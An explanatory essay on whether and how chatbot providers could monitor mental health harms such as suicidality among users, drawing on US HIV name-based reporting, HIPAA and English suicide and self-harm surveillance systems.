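# User privacy and the surveillance of mental health harms in conversational AI

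## What public health surveillance is and why chatbot conversations raise the question

Public health surveillance is the continuing, systematic collection, analysis and use of health data to guide action for a population. In 1741 the colony of Rhode Island required tavern keepers to report guests who showed signs of contagious disease, because sick people turned up at taverns more often than at the doctor's, as Lee recounts in *Health Information in the Background* (2014). American doctors and laboratories now report a long list of conditions to their state health department, with the patient's name and without asking the patient. The list varies by state and can include anthrax, plague, cancer, lead poisoning and workplace diseases. The department removes the identifiers and forwards the reports to the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

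A company that provides a chatbot, a program that converses in ordinary language, is now in a position somewhat like the tavern keeper's. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a woman of 29 who confided her suicidal thoughts to OpenAI's chatbot before her death, but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. The usual ways of tracking suicidal thoughts depend on a doctor, hospital or survey interviewer hearing about them. In her case, only the provider, which held the records of her conversations, could have counted her. OpenAI has published estimates of how common such conversations are among its users, which required analysing some of the most private text that people write.

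### Surveillance, research, medicine and policing

Public health surveillance and research often use the same methods but differ in what the results are for. In draft guidance from 2018, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) treats a direct link to a decision by a public health authority as the hallmark of surveillance. Federal rules normally require ethics board review and informed consent for federally supported research on people, but not for surveillance that a public health authority conducts or authorises.

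Rubel (2012), in *Justifying Public Health Surveillance*, thinks the distinction between research and routine practice has no moral weight of its own. The same data collection has counted as research when a federal agency ran it and as routine practice when a state did, and neither label determines how much intrusion is justified. That seems right, so a chatbot provider cannot justify analysing conversations merely by how it labels the analysis.

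In clinical care, a doctor owes loyalty to the individual patient, whereas public health surveillance staff serve a population and never meet most of the people in their files. Police use surveillance to find individuals and act against them. Under the World Health Organization's guidelines on the ethics of public health surveillance, WHO (2017), identifiable health data should not go to agencies likely to take such action. These purposes are hard to separate in chat logs, where the same sentence can be a symptom for a doctor, a data point for public health staff and evidence for police.

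### Counting, linking and reaching

Surveillance has three tasks: estimating how common a harm is (counting), connecting an exposure to later outcomes (linking), and contacting a particular person at risk (reaching). Each task requires a different amount of identifying information. Maya, an invented 24-year-old user, tells a chatbot on three evenings in one month that she wants to die, and on the third she describes a plan.

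To count her as one case rather than three, an analyst needs to know that the three conversations came from the same person. A random code on her account is enough to show this without her name, and the analyst can discard the code once the total is done.

Linking records requires more identifying information. To find out whether months of nightly chatbot use made Maya worse, or whether she later arrived in hospital after harming herself, someone must match the provider's record with the hospital's, using her name and date of birth or a code derived from them. Such matching is routine in workplace medicine. *Work‐Related Asthma From Exposure to Cardboard and Paper Products*, by Glanville, Reilly and Rosenman, drew on a Michigan registry whose investigators may read patients' health records without consent under state law, though the patients they interviewed had agreed to talk.

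Reaching Maya outside the conversation tonight requires her name and a telephone number or address, although the chatbot can show a crisis line's number to whoever is typing without knowing who that is. New York City's diabetes registry shows how quickly a surveillance system can move to contacting individual patients. Starting in January 2006, laboratories had to report every result of a standard blood sugar test to the city, and patients in the South Bronx with high readings were to receive a letter. Rubel notes that patients could decline the letters but could not opt out of the registry.

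Professional agreement also breaks down when surveillance is used to contact people. *Practical and Ethical Concerns in Implementing Enhanced Surveillance Methods* examined expert opinion on using HIV records to find patients who had dropped out of care. Most public health staff saw no need for consent, while community advocates and most privacy and legal experts wanted it. If a detector wrongly flags some harmless conversations, analysts who know its error rate can still correct the total, but when the aim is to contact people, every false alarm affects someone.

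Four grades of data correspond to these needs:

- **Identifiable data** point to a particular person, directly or through a combination of details such as age, town and employer.
- **Pseudonymised data** carry codes in place of names, and someone still holds the means to reverse them.
- **De-identified data** lack a set of listed identifiers, or an expert has judged them unlikely to reveal anyone, but some risk remains.
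- **Aggregate data** are totals or rates for groups, with no record for any one person.

Conversations are hard to anonymize because people write their jobs, their towns and their partners' names into the text. Even a proper release of aggregate data can create fears of stigma, according to *Ethical Dimensions of Public Health Surveillance*, Columbia Public Health's interview with Ronald Bayer, who co-wrote the WHO guidelines.

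### What counts as a case

Before anyone can count cases of a harm, someone has to write a case definition, the rule that decides what counts as one case. Suicidality covers suicidal thoughts, plans, intent and acts, and each is a different thing to measure. Someone who writes that they would rather not wake up tomorrow has expressed a thought, while Maya, on her third evening, has a plan. A rule that includes both will give a far larger number than a rule limited to plans, and both numbers are correct under their own definitions. The rule must also specify how to classify a novelist drafting a scene about suicide or a user worried that a brother is suicidal.

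Suicidality can be measured outside the conversation, because deaths and hospital admissions leave records and clinicians have standard questions about suicidal thoughts and plans. Dependence has far fewer such measures. Here it means use of a chatbot that harms or displaces a person's relationships, duties or wellbeing (OpenAI's term is "emotional reliance"), and it has no agreed clinical definition. Hours of use are not enough to identify it, since a housebound person may talk to a chatbot all day and be better for it. A chat log shows that someone skipped dinner or stopped calling a friend only if the user mentions it. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because loneliness may drive the use, or the use may deepen the loneliness. Two providers could therefore publish honest rates of dependence that are not comparable.

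### The argument for surveillance without consent

Health departments rarely ask people for consent before collecting their data for surveillance, and defenders of this practice have argued for it in detail. Lee, Heilig and White (2012) compared good practice at each of seven steps of surveillance, from design to action, with 13 frameworks of public health ethics. According to Lee's later account, they concluded that the frameworks support surveillance without consent if the system engages the communities it affects, collects only the data it needs, stores the data securely and uses them for public health action. WHO takes much the same position. The case for surveillance without consent rests on six premises, and each has critics.

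WHO treats public health surveillance as a common good. Everyone benefits when officials notice epidemics and hazards early, and nobody can secure that protection alone, so WHO reasons that everyone has a duty to contribute, even those who gain little. Rubel argues that a large total benefit does not by itself justify overriding an interest as deep as medical privacy. In Rubel's view, the state may override it when one person's secrecy would probably cause others serious injury, illness or death. Tuberculosis meets this test because an unreported patient can infect others, but diabetes hardly does.

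Suicidal thoughts look more like diabetes. But Rubel also accepts that reporting occupational disease can be justified, because one worker's illness may reveal a hazard to other workers. If a chatbot contributes to its users' distress, Maya's record protects other users in the same way. The justification therefore depends largely on whether chatbots contribute to distress, and the surest way to find out is to do the linking that needs to be justified.

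Surveillance without consent is defended as necessary because people who refuse may differ from people who agree, so a registry built on consent can give the wrong answer, and because asking a whole population may be impossible. Critics say officials tend to assume this without checking whether it is true. Rubel points out that nobody knew whether many New Yorkers would have left the diabetes registry if the city had let them, and WHO accepts that consent is the norm for routine health surveys. A chatbot provider could ask every user for consent on a single screen, so it cannot claim, as a cancer registry can, that asking is impractical. It can still reasonably worry that the most distressed users would be the most likely to refuse.

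WHO wants the benefits of surveillance to be in proportion to its risk of harm. *Ethical issues in public health surveillance* (Klingler, Silva and colleagues, 2017), a literature review that informed the WHO guidelines, lists 20 conditions that make surveillance without consent more acceptable. One is that no particularly sensitive information is collected, such as information about mental health. Collecting conversations about suicide would not meet this condition. That does not settle whether the surveillance is acceptable, because the conditions are considerations to weigh and some of them conflict. For example, surveillance is more acceptable if it collects data to protect children, but also if it collects no data from them.

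The size of the harm is also uncertain. Klingler and colleagues complain that ethicists seldom show how often surveillance leads to stigma. There is better evidence that people hide things to protect their privacy. In a Californian poll cited by Rubel, one person in eight had done so, for example by avoiding doctors or lying to them. If chatbot users did the same, those who had confided in nobody else would lose the most.

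**Security.** Whoever holds identifiable data must protect them, and WHO concedes that no protection is foolproof. Lee argues for holding less data because, for data that an agency will never use, "only two outcomes are possible: nothing or a breach." Even perfect security against outsiders would not prevent the holder from misusing the data.

**No sharing for unrelated purposes.** Under the WHO guidelines, police, security services and benefits agencies should usually get identifiable records only after due legal process. "Usually" allows exceptions, and laws can change after the data are collected. *Lessons learned from community engagement regarding phylodynamic research* points out that where criminal law singles out people with HIV, reusing their test results carries a danger that other surveillance lacks.

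WHO says that governments must use what they learn, and Lee does not count data collection without action as surveillance. This duty to act protects people from pointless intrusion, but it also creates pressure for more intrusion. Early in the HIV epidemic, when doctors had no treatment to offer, ethicists accepted surveys that tested blood without telling anyone their result. Once treatment existed, that position became hard to defend, and guidelines now recommend giving results to people who consent to receive them. A provider that can count people in Maya's situation faces the same pressure. If help exists, it becomes awkward for the provider to know that thousands of users are planning suicide but to have designed its system not to identify them.

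### Where a chatbot provider differs from a health department

A health department can meet some of these objections by pointing to its mandate, whereas a chatbot provider has only its terms of service. Elected legislators decide, directly or through the agencies they empower, what doctors must report, and voters can object. *Putting Public Health Ethics into Practice* proposes a general rule that where individual consent is impossible, a democratically legitimate public decision should take its place.

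American research rules draw the line in a similar place. HHS defines a public health authority as a government body with an official responsibility for public health, or someone acting under its contract or grant of authority. UCSF's *Public Health Surveillance vs. Research* explains that universities, health care organisations and non-profits do not qualify on their own, and SACHRP, a committee that advises HHS, wants the surveillance exemption read narrowly. An AI company does not qualify on its own either, but its surveillance could if a public health authority ordered, requested or authorised it, and the rules expressly mention injuries from consumer products. Otherwise, because the federal research rules mainly cover federally supported work, a company that studies its own logs with its own money will often have neither a public mandate nor a mandatory ethics review.

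It is unsettled whether such a firm owes its data to the public, and WHO called the question "unclear" in 2017. The claim would be stronger in an emergency, when WHO holds that everyone involved in surveillance must share data promptly. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), a speaker from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, declared "a public health emergency" at the first conference of the AI Psychological Research Coalition in October 2026. But a government, not a conference speaker, has to decide whether the situation warrants imposing that duty on a company.

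A provider that studies its own users has a financial interest in the result, because a high case count may bring lawsuits and regulation. The provider also writes the case definition, builds the detector and chooses whether to publish. It can lower the count without falsifying anything by narrowing its definition of a suicidal plan. Public bodies face such pressures too. WHO describes tuberculosis staff who had to choose between showing good results and losing their jobs. Providers can also use the same conversation records for product development or marketing, and WHO lists commercial use of surveillance data among the changes that call for new ethical scrutiny.

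The hardest difference is that the provider's own product may be causing the harm. The company therefore has a stronger duty than a bystander to look for harm, but also a reason to prefer not to find any. Michigan does not leave the study of work-related asthma to the employers whose dust may be causing it. Privacy can also become a convenient excuse. WHO recalls that when earlier health authorities used surveillance to justify rules on milk, housing and factories, businesses often framed their resistance as a defence of individual rights. A provider has a serious privacy argument for refusing to hand over Maya's conversations, but a much weaker one when an outside body asks only for totals, along with the definition and error rates behind them.

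## Reporting HIV cases by name in the United States

For about two decades, American health officials, doctors and people with HIV argued over whether a health department could track the virus without knowing who had it. Every state already required doctors to report AIDS, the late stage of the infection, by name. The dispute was over the larger group who had tested positive but were not yet ill. Like people who confide suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, they had reason to fear what an employer or relative might do with the information. People with that fear could stay out of the records by not getting tested.

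Until the mid-1990s, AIDS case counts gave a fair picture of the HIV epidemic. Then new drug combinations began to delay AIDS, and the counts no longer showed where the virus was spreading. In the CDC's December 1999 *Guidelines for National Human Immunodeficiency Virus Case Surveillance*, Fleming, Ward and colleagues gave figures from 25 states that counted both HIV and AIDS cases. People aged 13 to 24 made up 14% of new HIV diagnoses in those states but only 3% of AIDS diagnoses. Counting only AIDS cases would have missed much of the epidemic among young people.

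### The legal power to collect names

American states use their police power, a general authority to protect health and safety, to make doctors and laboratories report diseases. The CDC can only recommend what states should send it, and its list had 56 diseases when the National Academies described the system. For AIDS cases and HIV cases reported by name, states replaced the patient's name with a code derived partly from the surname before sending the report to the CDC.

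The leading U.S. Supreme Court case on named health records, *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), concerned prescriptions. A 1972 New York law required that the state receive a copy of every prescription for the most dangerous legal drugs, including opiates and amphetamines, with the patient's name, address and age. About 100,000 forms arrived each month. Patients and doctors sued, and two parents testified that they feared their children would be labeled as addicts because of the file. One child had stopped taking a medicine for that reason. A lower court blocked the law because New York had not shown that it needed the names. In twenty months, investigators had used the computer file in only two cases of suspected overuse by patients.

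The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that New York did not have to prove the names were necessary, because a state may try a reasonable measure and repeal it if it fails. The justices accepted that the file had discouraged some patients from taking drugs they needed, but thought the 100,000 monthly prescriptions showed that the public still had access. That figure is a weak measure of deterrence because it leaves out the patients who stayed away.

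New York's safeguards mattered to the outcome. Staff locked the forms in a vault and destroyed them after five years, no terminal outside the computer room could read the tapes, and only 17 health department employees had access to the files. Anyone who wilfully disclosed a patient's identity risked a year in prison, although a court could order disclosure in a criminal investigation. The Court expressly left open whether a system without comparable security would be constitutional. Justice Brennan, who agreed with the result, warned that central computer storage would "vastly increase the potential for abuse" and might one day need to be curbed.

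The constitutional right at issue in *Whalen* restrains governments, so it does not limit what a company does with its own files. The right would matter if a state ordered chatbot providers to hand over users' names.

Doctors must also comply with the federal privacy rule issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), which restricts the release of patients' records without their authorisation. The rule's public health exception, 45 CFR 164.512(b), permits disclosure to a public health authority that is legally authorised to collect information for preventing or controlling disease, injury or disability, and it expressly covers surveillance. Normally doctors may disclose only the "minimum necessary" for the purpose, and they may rely on a public official's assurance that a request meets this standard. But the standard does not apply to disclosures required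 by other laws, including state HIV reporting laws, so in practice state lawmakers and health officials decide how much identifying detail goes into the register.

HIPAA applies to health plans, clearinghouses that process health claims, health care providers that conduct billing and similar transactions electronically, and contractors that handle patient records for any of them. A company that runs a consumer chatbot usually falls outside these categories. When Maya, the invented user from the previous section, types that she wants to die, HIPAA does not protect her words, because the software company receiving them neither treats nor insures her. If a hospital hired the same company to run a chatbot for its patients, the company would generally have to follow HIPAA as the hospital's contractor.

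A consumer chatbot provider therefore does not need HIPAA's public health exception to send conversations to a health department, and HIPAA's minimum necessary standard does not limit what it sends. Its promises to users, consumer protection law and other privacy statutes may still limit these disclosures. The provider can also voluntarily adopt HIPAA's methods of de-identifying records.

### Codes in place of names

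From early 1994, Maryland and Texas tried to count HIV infections without names, using a 12-digit code made up of the last four digits of the patient's Social Security number, the date of birth, and one digit each for race and sex. Maryland, but not Texas, also required health care providers to keep a log matching codes to patients, so that the health department could ask follow-up questions, such as how a patient had become infected.

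The two states and the CDC reviewed the results in the CDC's *Evaluation of HIV Case Surveillance Through the Use of Non-Name Unique Identifiers* (1998). To estimate how many infections the systems missed, they checked whether people in the named AIDS register with a recent HIV diagnosis also appeared in the coded HIV reports.

| Measure, July 1994 to December 1996 | Maryland | Texas |
|---|---|---|
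| HIV reports in the coded register | 9,971 | 16,119 |
| Reports with a complete code | 71% | 62% |
| Known cases found among the complete codes | 50% (319 of 633) | 26% (454 of 1,762) |
| Median time from test to report | 20 days | 59 days for single reports, 173 days for batches |
| Follow-up | 44% of 72 providers kept the required log | 60% of 765 sampled reports led to a patient record |

Named HIV registers elsewhere had found between 74% and 97% of cases. The main weakness of the codes was the Social Security number, which was missing from 22% of Maryland's reports and 34% of Texas's. Texas staff checked the records of patients whose reports lacked the number and could not find it for 58% of them. The figure of 62% also overstates the share of complete codes in Texas, because staff had already excluded about 7,000 reports that lacked three or more parts of the code. Including those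 reports would lower the share to about 43%.

Some of the numbers, however, make the codes look worse than they were. A report with an incomplete code counted as a missed case even though the doctor had sent it, so the 50% and 26% combine failures to report with failures to fill in the form. One large laboratory in Maryland sent no reports at all, which could also have happened under a system of names. The 72 providers questioned about logs worked in nine rural and small-town counties with only 3% of the state's AIDS cases.

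The evaluation gave no duplicate rate for either state. According to Fleming and colleagues, Maryland's health department estimated that a complete and accurate code could distinguish one person from another more than 99% of the time. But nobody had published a test of how often two people shared a code when parts of it were missing. The CDC estimated that about 2% of named HIV cases reported from different states were duplicates.

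The coded data were also pseudonymised rather than anonymous, because someone with a list of names, birth dates and social security numbers could have worked out whom many of the codes belonged to. The CDC pointed out that Maryland's logs created a further risk, since every log was another list of people with HIV that could leak.

The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, argued that Maryland's system was improving and already met the state's needs. In comments on the CDC's draft guidance, it complained that the CDC had refused to fund code systems and then ignored how that refusal might have affected their performance. A later Maryland evaluation gave the ACLU's view some support, finding 88% completeness in data from a publicly funded testing site. But counsellors at such sites could ask clients directly for their social security numbers, whereas 70% of Maryland's reports came from private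 clinics, laboratories and community organisations.

In 1999 the CDC advised every state to report HIV cases by name. It also set standards for both name-based and code-based systems. A register should capture at least 85% of diagnosed cases, receive two thirds of them within six months, and have no more than 5% duplicates and no more than 5% incorrect matches. States could keep their codes, but federal money for surveillance would eventually depend on meeting these standards. The ACLU called the thresholds arbitrary.

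Texas had already switched to names by then. Maryland followed in April 2007, and Vermont became the last state to switch in April 2008. States changed partly because of the evidence on performance and partly because of funding. In 2006 Congress changed the formula for federal HIV treatment grants to count people with HIV as well as those with AIDS. It expected states to count them by name, so a state that kept using codes risked losing money for its patients.

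### Whether named reporting deterred people from testing

If named reporting kept people from taking an HIV test, it would harm their health and make the case count less complete. The CDC's *HIV Testing Among Populations at Risk for HIV Infection* reports the largest early survey, conducted in nine states in 1995 and 1996. Interviewers recruited men in gay bars, injection drug users on the street, and heterosexuals at clinics for sexually transmitted diseases. The analysis covered 2,370 people who had never had a positive test, 556 of whom had never been tested.

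Of those 556, 19% gave worry about having their name reported to the government as one reason, but only 2% called it the main reason. Far more were afraid to learn the result or thought they were unlikely to be infected. The gap between states was larger among gay and bisexual men who had not been tested. Of these men, 35% mentioned the worry in states with named reporting, compared with 11% elsewhere. But the survey included only 151 such men, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they called it their main reason.

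The same survey asked people whether they would take a test in the coming year under different rules. With anonymous testing and no reporting, 84% said they probably would. Without an anonymous option, the share was 72% with no reporting, 73% with reporting by code and 61% with reporting by name. Compared with no reporting, codes did not seem to reduce willingness to test, while names reduced it by about 11 percentage points. These were stated intentions, which people often do not follow.

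Changes in actual testing were less clear. The CDC and six state health departments compared tests at public sites in the year before and the year after named reporting began. Testing rose in four states and fell in two, and neither fall was statistically significant. The pattern was different among people who injected drugs, whose tests fell by 34% in Michigan and 15% in Louisiana but rose in three other states. The study had no comparison group, so it could not separate the effect of reporting from other changes in testing over the same period.

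New York introduced named reporting in June 2000. *Name-based HIV reporting doesn't deter testing* (Rauscher, 2008) describes a study in which Tesoriero and colleagues interviewed 761 people at high risk of HIV in Buffalo, Rochester, Syracuse and Albany. About 5% gave named reporting as a reason for delaying or avoiding a test, and only one person called it the most important reason. Testing in public programmes did not fall after the law took effect. However, the interviews left out New York City, and the testing data covered only about 22% of the state's tests, with none from private doctors.

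A more awkward limitation of all this evidence is that most people did not know the rules. In the nine-state survey, only 19% of respondents in states with named reporting knew their state's policy, and in New York it was 26%. A policy can hardly deter people who have never heard of it. The studies therefore show that named reporting did little visible damage while few people knew about it, but not what would have happened if it had been clearly explained to every patient before the test. Delgado, Scheer and colleagues (2004), in *Does Name-Based HIV Reporting Deter High-Risk Persons From HIV Testing?*, also noted that earlier research had left out places with high infection rates and politically active communities.

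Names did not clearly help health departments reach people, either. Osmond and colleagues studied nearly 2,000 people with AIDS in eight states (UCSF, 1999). People who had tested anonymously told an average of four partners about their infection. The average was also four for people whose names had been reported to the state, including partners notified by the health department. Contact from a health department did not bring patients into care sooner, according to California Healthline's *HIV NAMES-BASED REPORTING*. The case for names thus rested mainly on better data, and Osmond urged people to debate surveillance separately from its use in delivering services.

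### Virus sequences and a second use of medical data

Named registers later made possible molecular HIV surveillance, a use of patients' data that was not part of the original dispute. When a doctor treats someone with HIV, a laboratory often reads part of the virus's genetic sequence to see which drugs will work. Health departments also receive these sequences and compare them. HIV mutates quickly, so people whose viruses are nearly identical are probably close to one another in a chain of transmission. If such a cluster grows fast, the department can look for the people in it and offer testing, treatment or preventive drugs.

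*HIV Molecular Cluster Detection, United States* (2025) reports that the CDC identified 404 clusters of rapid transmission between 2018 and 2023. Of these, 80% involved more than one jurisdiction, so a single health department would have had difficulty detecting them. The justification for reusing the data is that it prevents infections, but the number of clusters found doesn't measure how many infections were prevented.

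Patients give blood for a resistance test so that their own treatment will work. *Achieving Greater Transparency* (2025), by a multidisciplinary group, notes that patients do not always learn when they take the test that the results are also used for public health, and argues that someone should actively tell them. Accepting named reporting of a diagnosis does not amount to agreeing to appear on a map of who may have infected whom.

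Many people with HIV also fear prosecution, because some states have criminal laws against exposing others to the virus. Similar viral sequences cannot prove that one person infected another, since a third person may have infected both, but a prosecutor or jury might misread them. NASTAD's *Cluster and Outbreak Detection and Response & Molecular HIV Surveillance* (2023), a statement from the association of state and territorial AIDS directors, also warned of prosecution, misuse in civil cases and action by immigration authorities. The association's members run these programmes, so they had little reason to exaggerate the risks.

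Networks of people living with HIV took their objections to the Presidential Advisory Council on HIV/AIDS (PACHA), which responded in October 2022 with its *Molecular HIV Surveillance and Cluster Detection and Response Resolution* (2022). According to CHLP's summary of the resolution (2022), the council wanted health departments to decide with people with HIV whether to use the method locally. It told departments to consider their state's criminal laws and data protections, and recommended notification in plain language. Molldrem, Smith and McClelland (2023) stress that the resolution was not binding.

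The CDC later changed its guidance to encourage health departments to be more open about the practice, though critics cited in HIV Justice Network's *Updated CDC guidelines on Molecular HIV Surveillance do not go far enough* wanted stronger protection. The agency last revised its *Cluster Detection and Response Guidance for Health Departments* (2024) in October of that year, and the guidance was still online in September 2026. The programme continues, and the CDC's *Cluster Report Form Instructions* (2025) set out which molecular clusters health departments should report. Some researchers have since tried to explain the method better. For example, Saldana's *From networks to narratives* (2026) presents a communication tool made with people with HIV.

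### What a chatbot provider could take from the HIV registers

Names were useful to HIV registers largely because many doctors and laboratories reported the same patient over many years. Staff used them to remove duplicates, match cases with death and tuberculosis records, and ask a doctor how a patient had become infected. A chatbot provider counting suicidal users of its own service can remove duplicates with a random code for each account, though it would still count people with several accounts more than once. The usefulness of names in HIV surveillance is therefore a poor reason for a provider to use them when estimating prevalence.

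Linking chat records to hospital records requires a shared identifier. The Maryland and Texas codes failed largely because one part of the code was often missing from the records. An email address would probably do worse, since hospitals may not record it and people change it. A researcher who promises to link chat data without names should first have to show, on a sample, how many true matches the method misses and how many false ones it makes.

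The HIV registers also provide two models for protecting names. Washington State collected names so that staff could offer services, then converted them into codes. The 1999 guidance proposed an optional system in which a state would encrypt the names with one key and the CDC would hold a second key needed to read them. The law would forbid the CDC to release its key for purposes outside public health. A chatbot provider and an independent health body could divide control over chat identifiers in the same way, so that neither could identify users alone.

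Anonymous testing was at least as important. The CDC made it a condition of federal HIV prevention money unless state law prohibited it, and accepted that people who tested anonymously would be missing from the count until they sought care elsewhere. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a way to talk without an account or a stored history. A provider that offered this would undercount distress, but people who feared being recorded could still talk.

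Security alone did not settle the dispute over virus sequences, because patients objected to an authorised use. This problem is worse with chat logs, since a provider can run a new detector over old conversations and learn things that neither it nor the user had in mind at the time. To prevent this, a rule would have to restrict both who may receive the data and which questions analysts may use it to answer, and require new approval and notice to users before anyone adds a question.

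## Suicide and self-harm surveillance in England

In England, researchers and officials track suicide and self-harm with records that identify people, mostly without asking for consent. One system covers the care of mental health patients who died by suicide, another records people who come to hospital after harming themselves, and a third collects police reports of deaths that look like suicide. All three record cases only after someone has harmed themselves or died, so they would miss Maya, the invented chatbot user, if she told only her chatbot that she wanted to die.

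### Deaths of mental health patients

The National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health (NCISH), based at the University of Manchester, has collected data for more than 28 years. It receives details of deaths across the UK registered as suicide or undetermined. NCISH staff then ask mental health services whether they treated the person in the year before death. If they did, the clinician responsible fills in a questionnaire about the patient's diagnosis, treatment, living situation, previous self-harm and last appointment. The form, NCISH's *Suicide Questionnaire* (2023), asks clinicians to consult any colleagues who helped manage the patient.

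The NCISH database now covers more than 178,700 suicides, including over 45,500 by patients, according to *Annual Report 2026* (Appleby, Kapur and colleagues, 2026). Between 2013 and 2023, patients accounted for 26% of suicides in the UK and Jersey. The other 74% had no recent mental health clinician for NCISH to question, so it knows far less about them.

At the last appointment, clinicians had judged the immediate risk of suicide to be low or absent in 81% of the patients who died. This figure does not measure how well clinicians predict suicide, because it leaves out their ratings of patients who survived. But a service that offered extra help only to patients rated as high risk would have missed most of those who died.

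The main weakness is delay. A coroner normally has to hold an inquest before a death enters the register as a suicide, and the questionnaires take more time. The report published in March 2026 stops at 2023, and its totals for the last three years are partly estimates.

NCISH has most clearly affected practice in the days after a patient leaves a psychiatric ward. Its earlier reports showed that deaths in the first week peaked around the third day, and the health service in England shortened its deadline for a follow-up appointment from seven days to 72 hours. The peak has since moved from days 3 and 5 in 2013–2016 to days 4 and 6 in 2020–2023, counting the day of discharge as day 1. Appleby and colleagues worry that early follow-up has postponed some deaths rather than prevented them. The evidence is thin, since the two later peaks consist of 20 and 19 deaths over four years, and the data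 for three of those years are incomplete. Detecting the shift required matching each patient's discharge date to a date of death.

To get information sooner, NCISH has asked every mental health trust in England since April 2024 to report suspected suicides without waiting for an inquest. (Trusts are the public bodies that run hospitals and mental health services.) The request covers in-patients and people who left a ward within the previous 14 days. Trusts reported 25 in-patient deaths in the first eleven months of 2025. An estimated 66 in-patients died by suicide across the UK and Jersey in 2023, so trusts are probably not reporting every death.

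NCISH publishes totals, percentages and rates. It leaves Jersey out of its charts of suicide rates and gives a three-year average instead, because only 106 people died by suicide there in eleven years. It reports the number of homicides by patients in Northern Ireland only as "fewer than 3". Yet its real-time figures include a group of four recently discharged patients. Four people are much harder to identify when they could be anywhere in England than when they are known to be in one town, so a single minimum count for publication would not suit every table.

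The questionnaire also covers "suicide-related internet use", such as visits to websites that encourage suicide. Clinicians reported it for 9% of patients. They can report only what they have learned from the patient, the family or an investigation, so this figure is an unreliable measure of what patients did online in private.

### Self-harm treated in hospital

Far more people harm themselves than die by suicide, and the Multicentre Study of Self-harm collects data on those who go to hospital. The University of Oxford's *Multicentre Study of Self-harm in England* lists five participating general hospitals, three in Manchester and one each in Oxford and Derby. The study records each patient's age and gender, the date, the method of self-harm, whether alcohol was involved and whether the patient received a psychosocial assessment, in which a clinician reviews their mental state, circumstances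 and needs. *Epidemiology and trends in non-fatal self-harm in three centres in England* used these fields, and notes that all three centres have approval to collect identifiable data without patients' consent.

Identifiers let researchers recognise returning patients and later check whether they have died. An obvious choice is the NHS number, which the National Health Service assigns to each patient. But hospitals cannot always trace the number of someone who arrives in an emergency, so a study that relies on it alone loses those patients. *The effect of using NHS number as the unique identifier for patients* examined 3,000 consecutive patients at six emergency departments to see whose numbers were missing and how those patients differed from the rest. The Texas HIV register had the same weakness when doctors left out social security numbers.

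The study publishes its results in research papers, with no fixed schedule, and its analysis of data from 2000 to 2007 appeared in 2010. Pooling several hospitals and years makes most groups large enough to publish safely. The UK Caldicott Guardian Council's *The use of patient information in research* warns that smaller groups need more care even after researchers remove the names. Caldicott Guardians are the senior staff responsible for confidentiality in health organisations.

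The National Elf Service's *Self harm on the rise but many denied mental health assessments* summarises the study's analysis of 13 years of data, which found that many hospital patients did not get a mental health assessment. National clinical guidance recommends a psychosocial assessment after self-harm. The University of Oxford, which runs the study and so is not a neutral judge of its influence, credits it with contributing to that guidance and to the suicide prevention strategies of 2002, 2012 and 2023.

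### Suspected suicides reported by police

During the COVID-19 pandemic, newspapers speculated about rising suicides while official figures lagged. Registering a suicide took five to six months on average even before the restrictions added to the delay, according to *Can Real-Time Surveillance Systems of Suspected Suicide Accurately Reflect National Suicide Rates?*. Researchers combined early reports that several areas were already collecting from police and coroners. These showed no rise after the first lockdown, and NCISH's later figures for patients also showed no rise in 2020.

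England now has a national surveillance system for suspected suicides. When someone dies suddenly, the police officer who attends records a suspected cause, and the force reviews the case before reporting it as a suspected suicide. The 39 forces send their records to the National Police Chiefs' Council. Six weeks after the end of each month, the council passes them to the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), part of the government's health department. According to its *Methodology*, OHID uses the person's age, gender, date and place of death, and method. The published figures do not link these records to anyone's medical history.

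OHID publishes the results every three months. OHID's *Near to real-time suspected suicide surveillance (nRTSSS) for England* (2026), released on 30 July, includes data up to April. The police had sent 433 records for that month, but the published rate used only 299 of them, from 27 forces covering 70% of the population.

The missing records result from a quality check. OHID compares each force's rate of suspected suicides over twelve months with the area's rate of registered suicides in earlier years. If the suspected rate is less than 85% of the registered rate, OHID assumes that the force is under-reporting and leaves it out of the monthly rates. The margin allows for chance and some real decline, but if an area cut its suicides by a fifth, OHID could mistake the improvement for under-reporting.

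OHID suppresses any count of five or fewer, but readers can often work out a single hidden number from the others. If a table gives 40 deaths in total and 37 among men, for example, the missing figure for women must be three. Statisticians therefore hide a second number as well, which they call secondary suppression. The monthly count of deaths among people recorded under a gender other than male or female is usually five or fewer, so OHID adds up only men and women to get its monthly total. This prevents anyone from finding the third figure by subtraction. The effect on the overall rate is tiny, but the monthly figures leave out those deaths altogether.

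The national rate fell from 11.6 per 100,000 in March 2026 to 10.2 in April, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even a complete rate would not reveal a few deaths connected with one website or chatbot, and OHID does not yet look for clusters. Local systems can do more. Doyle, Ainsworth and colleagues reviewed South Yorkshire's system for 2019 and 2020 in *Evaluation of a system for real-time surveillance of suicide in England* and found that it helped agencies identify clusters and respond quickly to emerging trends. It is harder to identify any change in practice that resulted from the national bulletin.

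### The legal route around consent

Under English case law, clinicians owe patients a duty of confidentiality. They can usually pass on what a patient said only with the patient's consent, under a legal obligation or for a strong public interest. The duty matters for suicide research because the legal definition of confidential patient information covers the dead as well as the living. Under *Approval standards and guidelines*, last updated in August 2025, information meets the definition if it is likely to identify someone, came from a relationship of confidence, and reveals something about the person's health or care. A police officer's notes on a death generally don't meet it.

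Section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 allows the health secretary to make regulations that set aside the duty of confidence for medical purposes. The current regulations were made in 2002 under the same power in an earlier Act. NHS Digital's *Appendix 1*, part of a guide for researchers, explains that if the regulations' conditions are met, a hospital can disclose identifiable records without consent and without breaching confidence. Most approvals, including those for suicide research, are given under regulation 5. They permit a hospital to disclose records but do not require it to, whereas American doctors were required to report HIV.

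Regulations under section 251 may not require anyone to process patient information mainly to decide the care of particular individuals. The section can therefore support counting and linking records, but it is poorly suited to a scheme whose main purpose is to find and treat people at risk.

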